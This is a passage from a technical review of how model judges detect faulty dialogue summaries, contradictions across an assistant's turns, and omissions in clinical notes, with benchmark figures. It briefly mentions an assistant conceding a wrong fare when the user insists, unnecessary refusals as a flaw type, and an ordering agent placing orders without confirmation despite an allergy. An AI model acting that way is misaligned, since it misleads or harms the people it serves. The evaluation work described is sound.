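| Missed turn | Dialogue | Skips a turn | 82.9 | 60.3 |
| Wrong turn sequence | Dialogue | Changes the order | 78.4 | 73.4 |
| Viewpoint distortion | Dialogue | Presents a speaker's claim as fact | 78.0 | 56.8 |
| Speaker misattribution | Dialogue | Names the wrong speaker | 70.8 | 72.9 |
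| Extrinsic context | Turn | Adds an explanation or a motive | 72.9 | 73.2 |
| Wrong linking | Turn | Joins details that don't belong together | 68.8 | 54.1 |
| Extrinsic conversation | Turn | Reports something nobody said | 62.8 | 64.7 |
| Changed meaning | Turn | Alters the sense of what somebody said | 55.0 | 51.6 |

Both judges performed close to chance on changed meaning. This category includes exaggerations, misread idioms and questions rewritten as statements. A suggestion rewritten as a decision probably belongs here too. If so, the judges are weakest on an error that matters a lot in meetings. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accept more change than the annotators did. If they are right, a stricter prompt might help, but their experiment doesn't test this.

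GPT-5 did best on missed turns, although model judges often overlook omissions. It probably helped that the prompt had GPT-5 check the conversation turn by turn. The task was also fairly easy, since a turn counted as covered if the summary mentioned it at all. Ramnath and colleagues didn't test whether judges notice smaller missing details.

Running a separate prompt for each type of error can increase the share of sound summaries that are wrongly flagged. If each of the eight prompts wrongly flagged 10% of sound summaries, independently of the others, 57% of sound summaries would receive at least one false flag (1 − 0.9⁸).

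In another experiment, the judges used a single prompt to decide whether a sentence contained any hallucination. With the DIAL-SUMMER error list in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 67.2% on whole summaries and 60.6% on single sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.4% and 62.5%. The lower sentence scores suggest that a judge can correctly flag a summary but pick the wrong sentence. With a plain definition of hallucination instead of the list, these two judges scored only 1 to 4 points lower. The list's advantage may be inflated, because the human labels follow the same list.

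### Earlier benchmarks and newer judges

Two works from 2024 supplied the other error lists that Ramnath and colleagues tried. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) used broadcast interviews and city council meetings of 800 to 1,200 words, which are closer to an office meeting than DIAL-SUMMER's two-party chats. Five models summarised each conversation, focusing on particular topics, and professional linguists labelled the 3,966 summary sentences. The paper's error list already included opinions stated as fact and errors of modality. In one example of a modality error, the summary stated that a judge allowed students to graduate, when the ruling only *could* allow it.

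GPT-4 was the best judge overall. On summaries of a conversation's main topics, its sentence-level balanced accuracy was 64.9% for interviews and 67.5% for council meetings. On marginal topics, it was 80.2% and 90.3%. Most of the summarisers invented more when a topic had barely come up, and Tang and colleagues think GPT-4 did better on these summaries because invented names and events are comparatively easy to spot. AlignScore, a small specialised model, did better than GPT-4 on main topics in interviews, at 69.2%.

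*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) had a judge sort each sentence of a summary into nine categories, seven of them specific errors. GPT-4 scored 86.4% at separating faulty sentences from sound ones, but it named the right type of error only 42.2% of the time. Song and colleagues tested FineSurE on news, although Ramnath and colleagues describe it as designed for dialogue. With the FineSurE list in its prompt, the newer GPT-5 scored only 59.9% on DIAL-SUMMER's sentences. The two tests differ in more than the kind of source, since the news summaries came from older systems whose errors were probably cruder. Still, a judge's score on news is a poor guide to its score on conversations. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) uses a similar nine-category prompt for dialogue and tells the judge not to penalise a sentence merely for paraphrasing or combining several turns.

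Judges have improved since 2024, at least on TofuEval. *FaithLens* (2025) compared judges on a larger collection that includes TofuEval, cleaned after an earlier review found 6.6% of the labels wrong and 9.1% of the examples ambiguous. The scores below are macro-F1 in percent.

| Judge | Interviews | Council meetings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 76.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 65.5 | 82.9 |
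| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 83.5 | 91.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.4 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.4 | 79.8 |

The most useful comparison is between the two DeepSeek rows, which show the same model with and without reasoning before it answers. Reasoning added 18 points on interviews and 8.5 on council meetings. Low-cost detectors vary widely on this material. *FaithLens* introduces a small model trained specifically to find unsupported claims, which scored 85.1 on interviews and 87.2 on council meetings and cost less to run than any judge in the table. But the best low-cost method in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) had a precision of 0.224 on TofuEval, so more than three in four of its flags were false alarms.

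Judges score around 80% or more on TofuEval, but GPT-5 scores only 60% to 67% on DIAL-SUMMER. This gap is harder to explain, and it is only approximate because the measures differ. Stricter labels for changed meaning seem a likelier cause than the new speaker and turn errors. GPT-5 detected most of those errors fairly well, so they can't be the main reason.

### Combining several metrics

If every checker is unreliable on its own, combining them might work better. Malin and colleagues tried this on short chat conversations that linguists had written for research. People rated each point in 100 machine-written summaries from 1 to 5, and each summary's score was the average of its ratings. The automatic metrics included a model judge, measures of word overlap and similarity in meaning, and a comparison of graphs that represent each text as entities and the relations between them.

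To combine the metrics, Malin and colleagues used an Explainable Boosting Machine. Such a model learns a separate curve for each metric from the human ratings and adds the results:

predicted rating = constant + f₁(judge's score) + f₂(word overlap) + f₃(graph match) + …

Each curve f determines how much a given score raises or lowers the prediction. Malin and colleagues then tested the combination on held-out examples.

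The benefit of combining metrics depended on the task. For long answers to questions, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.659 for the best single metric to 0.795 for the combination. For questions about a conversation, it rose from 0.461 to 0.507. For dialogue summaries, it went from 0.578 to 0.581, which is no real improvement, since the standard error of a correlation based on 100 rated summaries is about 0.07.

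Scoring each point of a summary separately was a simpler change and made far more difference. The correlation was 0.164 when the judge gave the whole summary a single score on a five-point scale, and 0.465 when Malin and colleagues averaged its scores for the separate points. Some of that gain may have come about because the human raters also worked point by point. In the point-by-point scoring, the judge compared each summary with one written by a person, not with the conversation, so a faithful detail that the person had left out could count against the summary.

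Malin and colleagues argue that fusing model judges with matching metrics should offset the bias of each, since the judges accept too much and the metrics reject too much. This couldn't happen on the dialogue summaries, because the matching metrics never found a match. The argument is also incomplete, because raising the passing score can correct a judge that is merely too lenient. A second checker helps only if it is right about texts that the first gets wrong.

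Suppose three checkers are each wrong about 20% of summaries and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. If all three are wrong about the same summaries, the majority is also wrong 20% of the time, and agreement between the checkers is falsely reassuring.

Language models' errors overlap. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check 235 news summaries that already had human labels. Two people reviewed every case where the models and the label did not all agree. The published rates imply that, under the revised labels, GPT-5 Mini was wrong about 23 summaries and Gemini about 9, and that both were wrong about 6 of the same summaries. Independent errors would have produced about one overlap (23 × 9 / 235). The true overlap could be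 larger, because nobody reviewed the cases where both models agreed with the original label. But the reviewers saw the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

A second judge can still help decide which summaries a person should check. The two models disagreed about 20 of the 235 summaries. If someone had checked only those 20 and agreed with the reviewers, 6 errors would have remained, compared with 9 for Gemini alone. Averaging the two scores would hide those disagreements.

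Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, describe a system at Cisco Webex that stores the scores from both of its judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The judges estimated what share of each summary's claims was accurate, across 114 meetings. Their estimates differed by 11 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on which model had written the summary. The three summarising models differed in average accuracy by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

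The judges in this system compare summaries with a reference list of topics, points and decisions, not with the transcript. By default, the same two models draft that list from the transcript, and people reviewed the lists for only 22 of the 114 meetings. If both models mistake Chloe's remark about the mobile version for a decision, the mistake becomes part of the reference, and a summary that repeats it will pass.

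## Later answers that contradict earlier ones

A model's next answer can be unfaithful to a conversation, just as a summary can. Suppose an assistant tells a traveller that the 9:40 costs £32, then ten turns later says it costs £45. The traveller may have already budgeted for the first price and may not notice the second. Here the later answer is the derived text, and the checker compares it with the assistant's earlier turns.

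### When a change is a contradiction

Two different prices don't always conflict. The verdict depends on what happened between "The 9:40 costs £32" and "The fare is £45".

| What happened in between | What the second answer is |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | A contradiction |
| The traveller asked about first class | An answer to a different question |
| The assistant said it had misread the fare table | A correction |
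| A new search returned £45, but the assistant didn't mention the change | An update that the traveller may miss |
| The traveller insisted on £45 and the assistant gave in | A concession, possibly a wrong one |

A checker given only the two sentences could not tell these cases apart. Sometimes the later answer only changes the emphasis. For example, if the assistant first calls the 9:40 cheap and later calls it slow, both descriptions can be true.

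*Beyond Correctness* (2026) defines contradiction strictly, for use within a single response. Two claims contradict each other only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions and at the same time, they cannot both be true, and the response withdraws neither. The definition also suits separate turns, but the checker then has to read everything that follows the first claim. A judge prompt in *AbductionBench* (2026) takes this approach to a model's reasoning. The judge receives the whole numbered sequence of steps and flags one only if a later step contradicts it and the model never acknowledges the conflict.

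The order of the turns matters as well. If the assistant says a fare is £32, corrects it to £45 and later goes back to £32 without comment, only the second change is a contradiction, though both involve the same two prices. An apology doesn't prove that the assistant has changed its answer, either. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that a model can acknowledge a clarification and still answer from the interpretation it should have dropped. For example, the assistant might agree that the fare is £45 and then quote £64 for two tickets, still using the £32 fare.

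A checker that reads a long transcript in chunks will miss contradictions between statements in different chunks. *M³Exam* (2026) therefore uses a separate prompt to look for conflicts between distant parts of a generated dialogue. This prompt gives the model the problems already found and a summary of each user message, so the model would probably miss a small change in the assistant's wording.

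### Contradictions planted on purpose

The MultiChallenge benchmark tests four abilities, including self-coherence, or whether an assistant stays consistent (Gupta and Siegel, *MultiChallenge Update*). Scale AI, which developed the benchmark, accepted only conversations on which at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed, so the scores are a poor measure of how often models contradict themselves in ordinary use. Scale Labs reports scores of 65.67 for Gemini 3 Pro, 63.41 for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 58.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, but these combine all four abilities, and newer models have since replaced all three.

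*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges notice a contradiction. Each test item is a pair of invented conversations about the same document, such as a machine-learning paper or a company's annual report. One conversation is sound, and the other has one of seven types of flaw in a single answer. The generator chooses the flaw and where to put it, so the correct verdict is known in advance.

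To create a self-contradiction, the generator (GPT-5.5) has to keep the earlier answer correct and make a later one subtly inconsistent with it. The later answer might change "primary factor" to "one of several factors", or imply something that conflicts with the earlier claim. Its wording has to differ from the earlier answer's so that a judge can't find the flaw by matching phrases.

GPT-5.5 writes the sound conversation separately, because a judge could look for the difference between a flawed conversation and its corrected copy. The sound conversation gives the assistant a similar opportunity to go wrong, but the assistant either keeps its qualifiers the same or explains what has changed and why.

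GPT-5.5 also checked that each pair had the flaw in the intended turn and nowhere else, and that the document supported every claim in the other turns. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. Tang and colleagues then dropped the pairs on which all the judges agreed. They read a sample of 120 pairs and dropped 17 that they found ambiguous or mislabelled. They also dropped the hardest 5% of pairs, where labelling errors were most common. That left 652 pairs, of which 88 contained a self-contradiction.

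A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. With three turns per conversation, random guessing would succeed about once in 42 tries. Tang and colleagues rated 21 judges and all the pairs on one scale, much as chess players are rated against each other:

probability that the judge is right = judge's strength / (judge's strength + pair's difficulty)

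On the published scale, a judge has a 50% chance of getting a pair right when the pair's rating equals its own, and about a 91% chance when the pair is rated 400 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest judge rating, 1959, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b had the lowest, 762.

Self-contradiction was moderately hard to identify. The hardest flaws were failing to ask for clarification, with a median difficulty rating of 1525, and disorganised answers, at 1475. The easiest were unnecessary refusals and invented answers, both at 849. A typical self-contradiction is rated between 849 and 1475, which implies that Gemini 3.1 Pro would identify it correctly at least 94% of the time and gpt-oss-20b at most 38%. Weak judges often mislabelled self-contradiction as evasion, which explains some of their failures.

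These figures probably overstate the judges' ability. The prompt stated that one conversation contained exactly one flawed answer, and it defined all seven flaws. A checker in ordinary use doesn't know whether anything is wrong, and this test can't measure how often it would flag a sound conversation. In a smaller test, the judges scored conversations one at a time from 1 to 10, without knowing whether there was a flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones, but the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges.

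The definition of the flaw also covers more than strict contradiction. A primary factor can be one of several, so both statements in that example may be true. The test partly measures whether judges notice that an assistant has weakened a claim without saying so. A checker built to report only incompatible claims would be right to pass some of these answers.

Improving the prompt helped less than using a better judge. Tang and colleagues wrote four new prompts for Claude Opus 4.7, including one explaining that a contradiction counts even when it concerns a side remark, but none made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6 with the original prompt. The rankings also depended on which model wrote the conversations. When Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the generator, Opus 4.7 rose from 11th place to 3rd, GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first.

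### Storing each fact and testing the next one

A judge that reads the whole conversation has to remember every earlier claim. Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, instead have a program build a store of claims as the conversation proceeds. It works as follows:

1. A language model extracts facts from each turn as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "9:40 train, costs, £32". It also labels each fact, for example as a statement or advice, and records whether the property can have only one value at a time.
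2. The program stores each fact with its turn number. It merges subjects with similar meanings, so that "the 9:40" and "the 9:40 train" become one entry.
3. For each new fact, it retrieves the earlier facts about the same subject or object.
4. If the user asked for a revision, with a word such as "change", "replace" or "instead", the program leaves the facts concerned out of the comparison.
5. It runs a fixed series of tests on the remaining pairs. They look for a negation in only one of the facts, opposites such as "increases" and "decreases", different numbers, and different values for a property that can have only one. A weaker test for drift in meaning comes last.

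The first test that detects a conflict assigns it a confidence of 0.95 for a negation or 0.92 for a number. The turn's coherence score is 1 minus the highest confidence. If the assistant changes the fare from £32 to £45, the number test should detect the conflict, giving a score of 0.08. The program also returns the two conflicting facts and the name of the test, so a person can check the finding quickly.

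Once the facts have been extracted, the same input always gives the same result. Most errors in practice come from the extraction. Shil and Samui report that the extractor sometimes produces incomplete facts, which then fail to match the earlier facts they should be compared with. Lost qualifiers would cause both missed contradictions and false ones. If the extractor reduces "refundable until Friday" to "refundable", the program will miss the contradiction when the assistant later promises a refund on Saturday. If it drops "first class" from a question about another fare, the program will report a false contradiction.

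Step 4 can also miss the assistant's own corrections, because the program checks only the user's message for signs of a revision. If the assistant admits that it misread the fare and gives the right one, the number test can still treat the correction as a contradiction.

On test conversations with planted errors, SKG-Eval averaged an F1 of 79.8%. A GPT-4o judge scored 60.4% with the full history and 47.8% without it. When the planted error was a changed number, SKG-Eval scored 71% and the GPT-4o judge with the history scored 47%. Processing 1,000 turns cost $0.71 with SKG-Eval and $27.10 with that judge.

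The comparison is weak evidence that SKG-Eval would outperform a current judge. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Shil and Samui built only six test sessions, each designed around one of their program's own mechanisms. One session treats "I wash dirty dishes" followed by "I sweep the kitchen floor" as a strong divergence in meaning, although a person can do both. The results on MultiChallenge conversations, which Shil and Samui didn't design, are more persuasive. SKG-Eval's scores for whole conversations had a rank correlation of 0.74 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o when given the history. But those scores also reflect relevance and continuity, so they don't show how well SKG-Eval detects contradictions specifically.

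### A judge inside a working ordering agent

Planted errors can't show which of an agent's own errors a judge misses. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. The agent was in commercial use, but the conversations came from a test program that played customers of a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. Most conversations had five to nine customer turns. A built-in judge scored each one for brand voice, personalisation and how well the agent understood the customer's intent, and could also note a suspected bug.

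An analyst established the defects independently by reading the full conversations and the agent's tool calls, and recorded a pattern only if it recurred. In the largest review, a second reviewer tried to refute each finding and confirmed 85 of 147. Human reviewers can also disagree. Two annotators separately labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common (Cohen's kappa 0.61).

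In the first batch, the automatic system caught 2 of the 9 recurring patterns the analyst had found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 confirmed defects. Zhang and colleagues estimate its overall recall at about 18%, but they warn that the things counted differ between batches.

The zero reflects the system's pass-or-fail gate, which ignored the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, but none of them triggered a failure. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge filed 113 of these under brand voice because it had no category for them. Zhang and colleagues don't match the notes to the confirmed defects, so the judge's own recall is unknown, and the 18% applies only to the system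 as a whole.

The defects that the system missed most often depended on earlier turns. Zhang and colleagues rate its detection in words instead of percentages:

| Defect | What the checker needs | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | One turn | Medium |
| Reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| Wrong price or total | One turn and the cart | Low |
| Item in the cart that nobody ordered | Several turns | Low |
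| Order placed without confirmation, or confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very low |
| Agent loses track of which order the customer is confirming | The whole session | Almost none |

In one test, the customer asks for the total of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then says to confirm "my order". To check the agent's response, a judge has to connect that phrase with a proposal three turns earlier. In another test, a customer with dairy in the cart mentions an allergy and asks to confirm the order anyway. Neither case has to contain two sentences that contradict each other, so a program that only compares statements could miss both.

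Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge the cart's contents before and after each turn, adding categories for such defects, and connecting those categories to the gate. They haven't tested these changes. The first should help with defects that the judge can't detect from the dialogue alone, and the other two would at least stop the system from discarding defects the judge already detects.

### When the earlier answer was wrong

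Consistency with an earlier answer is useful only if that answer was correct. A judge prompt in *ToolTurns* (2026) defines consistency partly as reusing facts from tools "without changing them". On a strict reading, an assistant that misread a fare would lose points for correcting the mistake. *PAIR* (2026), which concerns training agents, deliberately separates consistency from correctness by pairing two kinds of turn. A judge that rewarded consistency would prefer the first kind, such as a redundant search, which fits the conversation but achieves nothing. The second kind takes the right action, even though it may contradict an error just before it.

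Assistants often stick to their earlier mistakes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing a model's earlier replies from its context. Four models, including GPT-5.2, wrote the next answer in real conversations between people and chatbots, using different versions of the history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with one written from the full history.

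Replacing every earlier reply with a placeholder but keeping the user's messages lowered the quality of the answers modestly, and they stayed on topic about as well as before. When the judge also saw only the user's messages, the answers often did about as well as those written from the full history. Replacing the replies with one-sentence summaries worked best, often better than keeping the full text, although summarising a history can also lose instructions. Removing the whole history, including the user's messages, made the answers much worse.

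One reason is that 36.4% of the later user messages made sense without any history. Another is that models carried their own errors forward. In one conversation, a user asked for code to plot data with one method, and later with another. The model copied a setting from its earlier reply that didn't belong in the new code, but wrote correct code when that reply was removed from its context. Removing earlier replies also partly restored accuracy on maths problems whose details arrived over several turns, where models had been building on details they had invented earlier.

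Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, found this kind of carry-over in 104 of 729 answers from GPT-5.2 (14.3%). For the three most common types, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the 96 affected answers. The judge no longer found the problem in any of them. This suggests that the content of the earlier replies caused the problem, rather than the length of the context, though some of the improvement was inevitable because a model can't repeat a mistake that has been removed from the conversation.

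A checker that detects only contradictions would pass many of these answers, because repeating a false claim is consistent. When it finds a conflict, it should report both statements with their turn numbers, without deciding which is wrong. If the transcript includes the fare search, the checker can compare £32 and £45 with the result. Otherwise, it can report to the traveller only that the assistant has quoted two prices.

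## Missing facts in clinical notes: what a model judge fails to see

A checker can catch an assistant contradicting itself by comparing two statements in the transcript, but to catch an omission, it has to find something in the transcript that the summary leaves out. The most detailed tests of whether models can do this concern clinical notes. Some clinics use software called an ambient scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The doctor signs the note, and the next clinician may rely on it without seeing the transcript. In three earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in machine-written notes.

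Evaluations of clinical notes often start from the claims in the note. In the Beyond Transcription Challenge, a 2026 competition, teams built systems that turn recordings of doctor-patient conversations into notes. Olev and Alumäe (2026) describe their winning entries and the scoring in *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*. A model judge split each note into single claims and checked each one against the transcript. For the best system, 0.08% of the claims had no support in the transcript and 0.16% contradicted it. These rates can't measure missing facts, but the judge also rated coverage on a scale from 1 to 5. Among the top three entries in the track for larger models, the one with the highest faithfulness score (4.81) had the lowest coverage score (4.32).

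The winning system in that track scored 4.50 for coverage, but its notes contained only 54% of the medical terms in the reference notes. Differences in wording could explain much of the shortfall, and the references, which another model wrote, may include terms that a good note doesn't need. But a judge that overlooks omissions would also give high coverage scores, so the 4.50 is hard to interpret.

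Fox and colleagues tested how often model judges overlook facts missing from clinical notes. They work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI systems, and have a commercial interest in the result. They designed one of the two methods that did best in their tests, and one of the weaker judges came from their product. They have published the test notes, the prompts and nearly all the judges' answers.

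### An answer key from the transcript

The test needed notes in which a particular fact was certainly missing. Fox and colleagues used two public collections of mock consultations, one British and one American, and added some they wrote themselves. The public collections include clinicians' notes, and researchers usually score a machine's note against these. A model compared 98 of the clinicians' notes with their transcripts and found that every note had at least one discrepancy that was material, meaning it could change how a reader understands or treats the patient. It found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per British note and 7.1 per American note.

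More than half of the discrepancies in the British notes, counting minor ones, were missing facts. If a scribe leaves out the same fact as the clinician did, the scribe's note will be marked complete when the clinician's note is used as the answer key. Other notes recorded a guess as a definite diagnosis. In one case, the doctor had said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note gave the contusion as certain. The clinicians' notes are therefore a poor list of what the transcripts established, though they aren't necessarily bad notes, since British notes are brief by design and the auditing model was strict.

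Fox and colleagues therefore built a fact sheet for each consultation. A model read only the transcript and listed the facts that a complete note should contain, each with a short supporting quotation. Three more model calls audited the sheet. One compared the facts with the transcript, another judged whether they mattered and whether anything important was missing, and the third looked for information that could not have come from the transcript. A sheet with a serious problem got one revision, and they normally dropped it if the problem remained. Their first extraction prompt failed on 19 of the 57 British recordings, partly because the model listed garbled speech recognition output as definite facts. Corrections to the prompt, the input and the rules for dropping sheets cut the failures to 4.

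They already had human-written lists of facts for 30 of their own consultations. The extraction recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the 27 lists whose new sheets passed the audit. The new sheets were also longer, with 42 facts per consultation instead of 24. They then narrowed the sheets to core facts, without which a competent clinician would consider the note deficient, but most sheets were still longer than the human lists. The test therefore holds notes to a stricter standard than many doctors would. Finally, they produced clean notes by having a model correct the clinicians' notes to match the sheets.

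### Removing one fact

Removing a fact from a note can take more than one deletion, because 32% of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. Suppose a note lists clindamycin, an antibiotic, under "Allergies", and the plan reads, "Doxycycline, because of the clindamycin allergy." Deleting the entry under "Allergies" still leaves the fact in the plan. Fox and colleagues classified each omission by how much of the fact survived. The right-hand columns of the table show how many omissions of each severity their main test set contains.

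| What survives | The plan in the example | Critical | Supporting | Peripheral | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Doxycycline." | 85 | 36 | 29 | 150 |
| A fragment | "Doxycycline, because of an allergy." | 44 | 34 | 8 | 86 |
| A restatement | "Doxycycline, because of the clindamycin allergy." | 22 | 33 | 2 | 57 |

A critical omission, such as a missing allergy, could change the patient's care or create a safety risk. A supporting omission weakens the record but probably doesn't change the patient's care, and a peripheral one has no plausible clinical consequence. Two models from different companies graded severity with a written rubric and agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa 0.66). When they disagreed, the milder grade counted. Without the rubric, two models agreed barely more than chance (kappa 0.18), though that comparison used different models and fewer items.

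A panel of two models then checked the newly edited notes. It rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. Fox and colleagues excluded the rejected notes.

The finished set has 500 pairs, each with a flawed note and a clean version of it. In 298 pairs the flawed note is missing a fact, and in 202 it has an added or altered one. Five of the omission pairs came from consultations used to tune prompts, so the main results exclude them and cover 293 omissions, 95 additions and 107 alterations.

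### Two ways to score a judge

*Paired discrimination* measures how reliably a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half the share of ties

One judge gave the flawed note the lower score in 27% of the omission pairs and tied in 63%. Counting each tie as half, its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63 / 2, or about 0.585, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

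This score shows whether the judge's answers contain any information about the missing fact, but a clinic can't use it on a new note because it has only the note that the scribe wrote. If it also had a complete version, it wouldn't need a judge. The judge gets one note and either flags it or doesn't, so the relevant measures are its recall on notes with omissions and its false-alarm rate on clean ones. Fox and colleagues call a judge usable if its recall exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than chance would explain and it flags no more than 10% of clean notes.

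### What eight judges found

Fox and colleagues built eight judges by varying three things: whether the judge assessed faithfulness alone or completeness as well, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether it gave one answer or eight that the program combined. All eight used GPT-5.4 without reasoning before the answer. Their paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on notes with added or altered content, but from 0.50 to 0.63 on notes with omissions. The table shows four of these judges.

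| Judge | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Recall on omissions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes/no, one answer | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Both criteria, yes/no, one answer | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both criteria, 0–10, one answer | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both criteria, 0–10, eight answers | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

None of the eight judges was usable on single notes. The last judge in the table was the best at ordering pairs, but it flagged notes with omissions barely more often than clean ones. It did somewhat better when the omitted fact was critical (0.683) or completely missing (0.690).

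Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same asymmetry. With the prompt from the third row, it scored 0.961 on added or altered content and 0.683 on omissions. But it flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and only 2.1% of the clean ones, so the failure on single notes depends partly on the model. It may also depend on reasoning, which users can't switch off completely in Gemini.

### Remedies that mostly moved the threshold

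Each of the three choices slightly improved paired discrimination on omissions. Asking about completeness added 0.05 on average, scoring from 0 to 10 added another 0.05, and combining eight answers added 0.04. Even with these gains, the judge was not usable. With one yes-or-no answer, asking about completeness made the judge flag more notes whether or not they omitted facts, raising recall from about 10% to 40% and false alarms from 9% to 32%.

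A clearer test used other clinical texts, in which physicians had labelled errors that were all wrong content rather than omissions. Asking the model to check completeness still raised recall from 87.8% to 96.8% and the false-alarm rate from 52.8% to 72.9%, even though there were no labelled omissions to find. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%, recall was the same with and without the request.

Fox and colleagues also reworded the prompt for their own product's judge, which included the sentence "Omissions are NOT errors." Deleting the passages that excluded omissions lowered recall from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an explicit instruction to report clinically significant omissions then raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings, so the added instruction did more than lower the threshold for flagging errors. However, that rate was still above the 10% limit, and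 the judge's paired discrimination on omissions was only 0.556.

The last remedy was automatic prompt optimisation with GEPA, which runs a prompt on training examples, has a second model read the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the versions that score better. The main search used 45 consultations for training and another 20 for selecting prompts, and held back 47 for the final test. On the 20, the best new prompt for judging a whole note raised recall from 2% to 25% with no extra false alarms. The improvement did not carry over to the 47 unseen consultations, where, with eight answers combined, recall was 8.4% with the new prompt and 13.0% with the original.

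These searches were limited because every candidate prompt had to work without reasoning. In an earlier search, the winning prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, but the judge couldn't work through these steps without reasoning. Fox and colleagues later ran the same prompt with reasoning switched on and up to 12,000 tokens for each answer, and it became one of the two methods that worked.

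### Listing the facts, then checking each one

The other method is a pipeline that divides the same procedure between several calls:

1. Claude Opus 5 reads the transcript and lists about 39 clinically important facts. It never sees the note, so the note can't influence the list.
2. GPT-5.5 removes facts that are unsupported, duplicated or out of place in a note, and grades the severity of the rest.
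3. GPT-5.4 reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. GPT-5.5 looks again for the absent facts. If it finds one, it must quote the note, and code verifies the quotation.
5. The program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The rule in step 5 found more omissions than the more obvious approach of flagging notes that cover a low share of the facts. One missing fact out of 38 lowers coverage by less than 3 percentage points. In a test on the 47 unseen consultations, coverage averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a coverage threshold found 7.6% of the omissions, and the rule found 20.6% from the same verdicts. Fox and colleagues devised the rule after seeing these verdicts, so this result may overstate how well it works. However, the rule also found 27.8% of the 162 omissions in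 the main set that had played no part in devising it.

The optimised prompt does everything in one call and returns a score from 0 to 10. The program flags any note that scores below 10. The table compares both methods with the best of the eight judges on the full test set.

| | Best of the eight judges | Pipeline | Single optimised call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on omissions | 8.3% | 24.6% | 36.9% |
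| Recall on critical omissions | Not reported | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 6.5% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.036 | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | A score | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

The single call finds more omissions at about a tenth of the price, but the price gap can be smaller. The pipeline's first two steps run once per consultation, so its cost falls to about $0.14 when a clinic checks several notes from the same consultation. One run of the optimised prompt costs $0.046, but the 36.9% comes from a majority vote over three runs, which would cost roughly $0.14. Single runs found 38.6% to 41.0% of the omissions, with false-alarm rates of 6.2% to 9.8%.

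If 100 out of 1,000 notes lacked a fact, then at the rates in the table the single call would flag 37 of them and 56 sound notes. The pipeline would flag 25 of them and 24 sound notes. A clinician can also check the pipeline's flags faster, because verifying "clindamycin allergy missing" takes seconds, while a score of 9 requires rereading the note against the transcript. The optimised prompt does include an instruction to list what is missing, but Fox and colleagues tested only its score.

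The pipeline is poor at finding invented facts, as is any checker that starts from the facts in the transcript. On added or altered content, its coverage score had a paired discrimination of 0.661, worse than any of the eight judges. A clinic that used the pipeline would also need a separate faithfulness judge. The single call checks for both missing and invented facts, and it scored 0.978.

### How far to trust the improvement

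The pipeline may have an advantage because it closely resembles the procedure that produced the answer key. Both list facts from the transcript, and they use some of the same models. Fox and colleagues respond that a simpler fact-listing method, with its own prompts and a different model extracting the facts, did equally well on the unseen consultations (0.801, compared with an average of 0.786 for a two-step version of the pipeline). That makes shared prompts or models an unlikely explanation for the pipeline's score, but any method based on a list may still have an advantage in a test built from lists.

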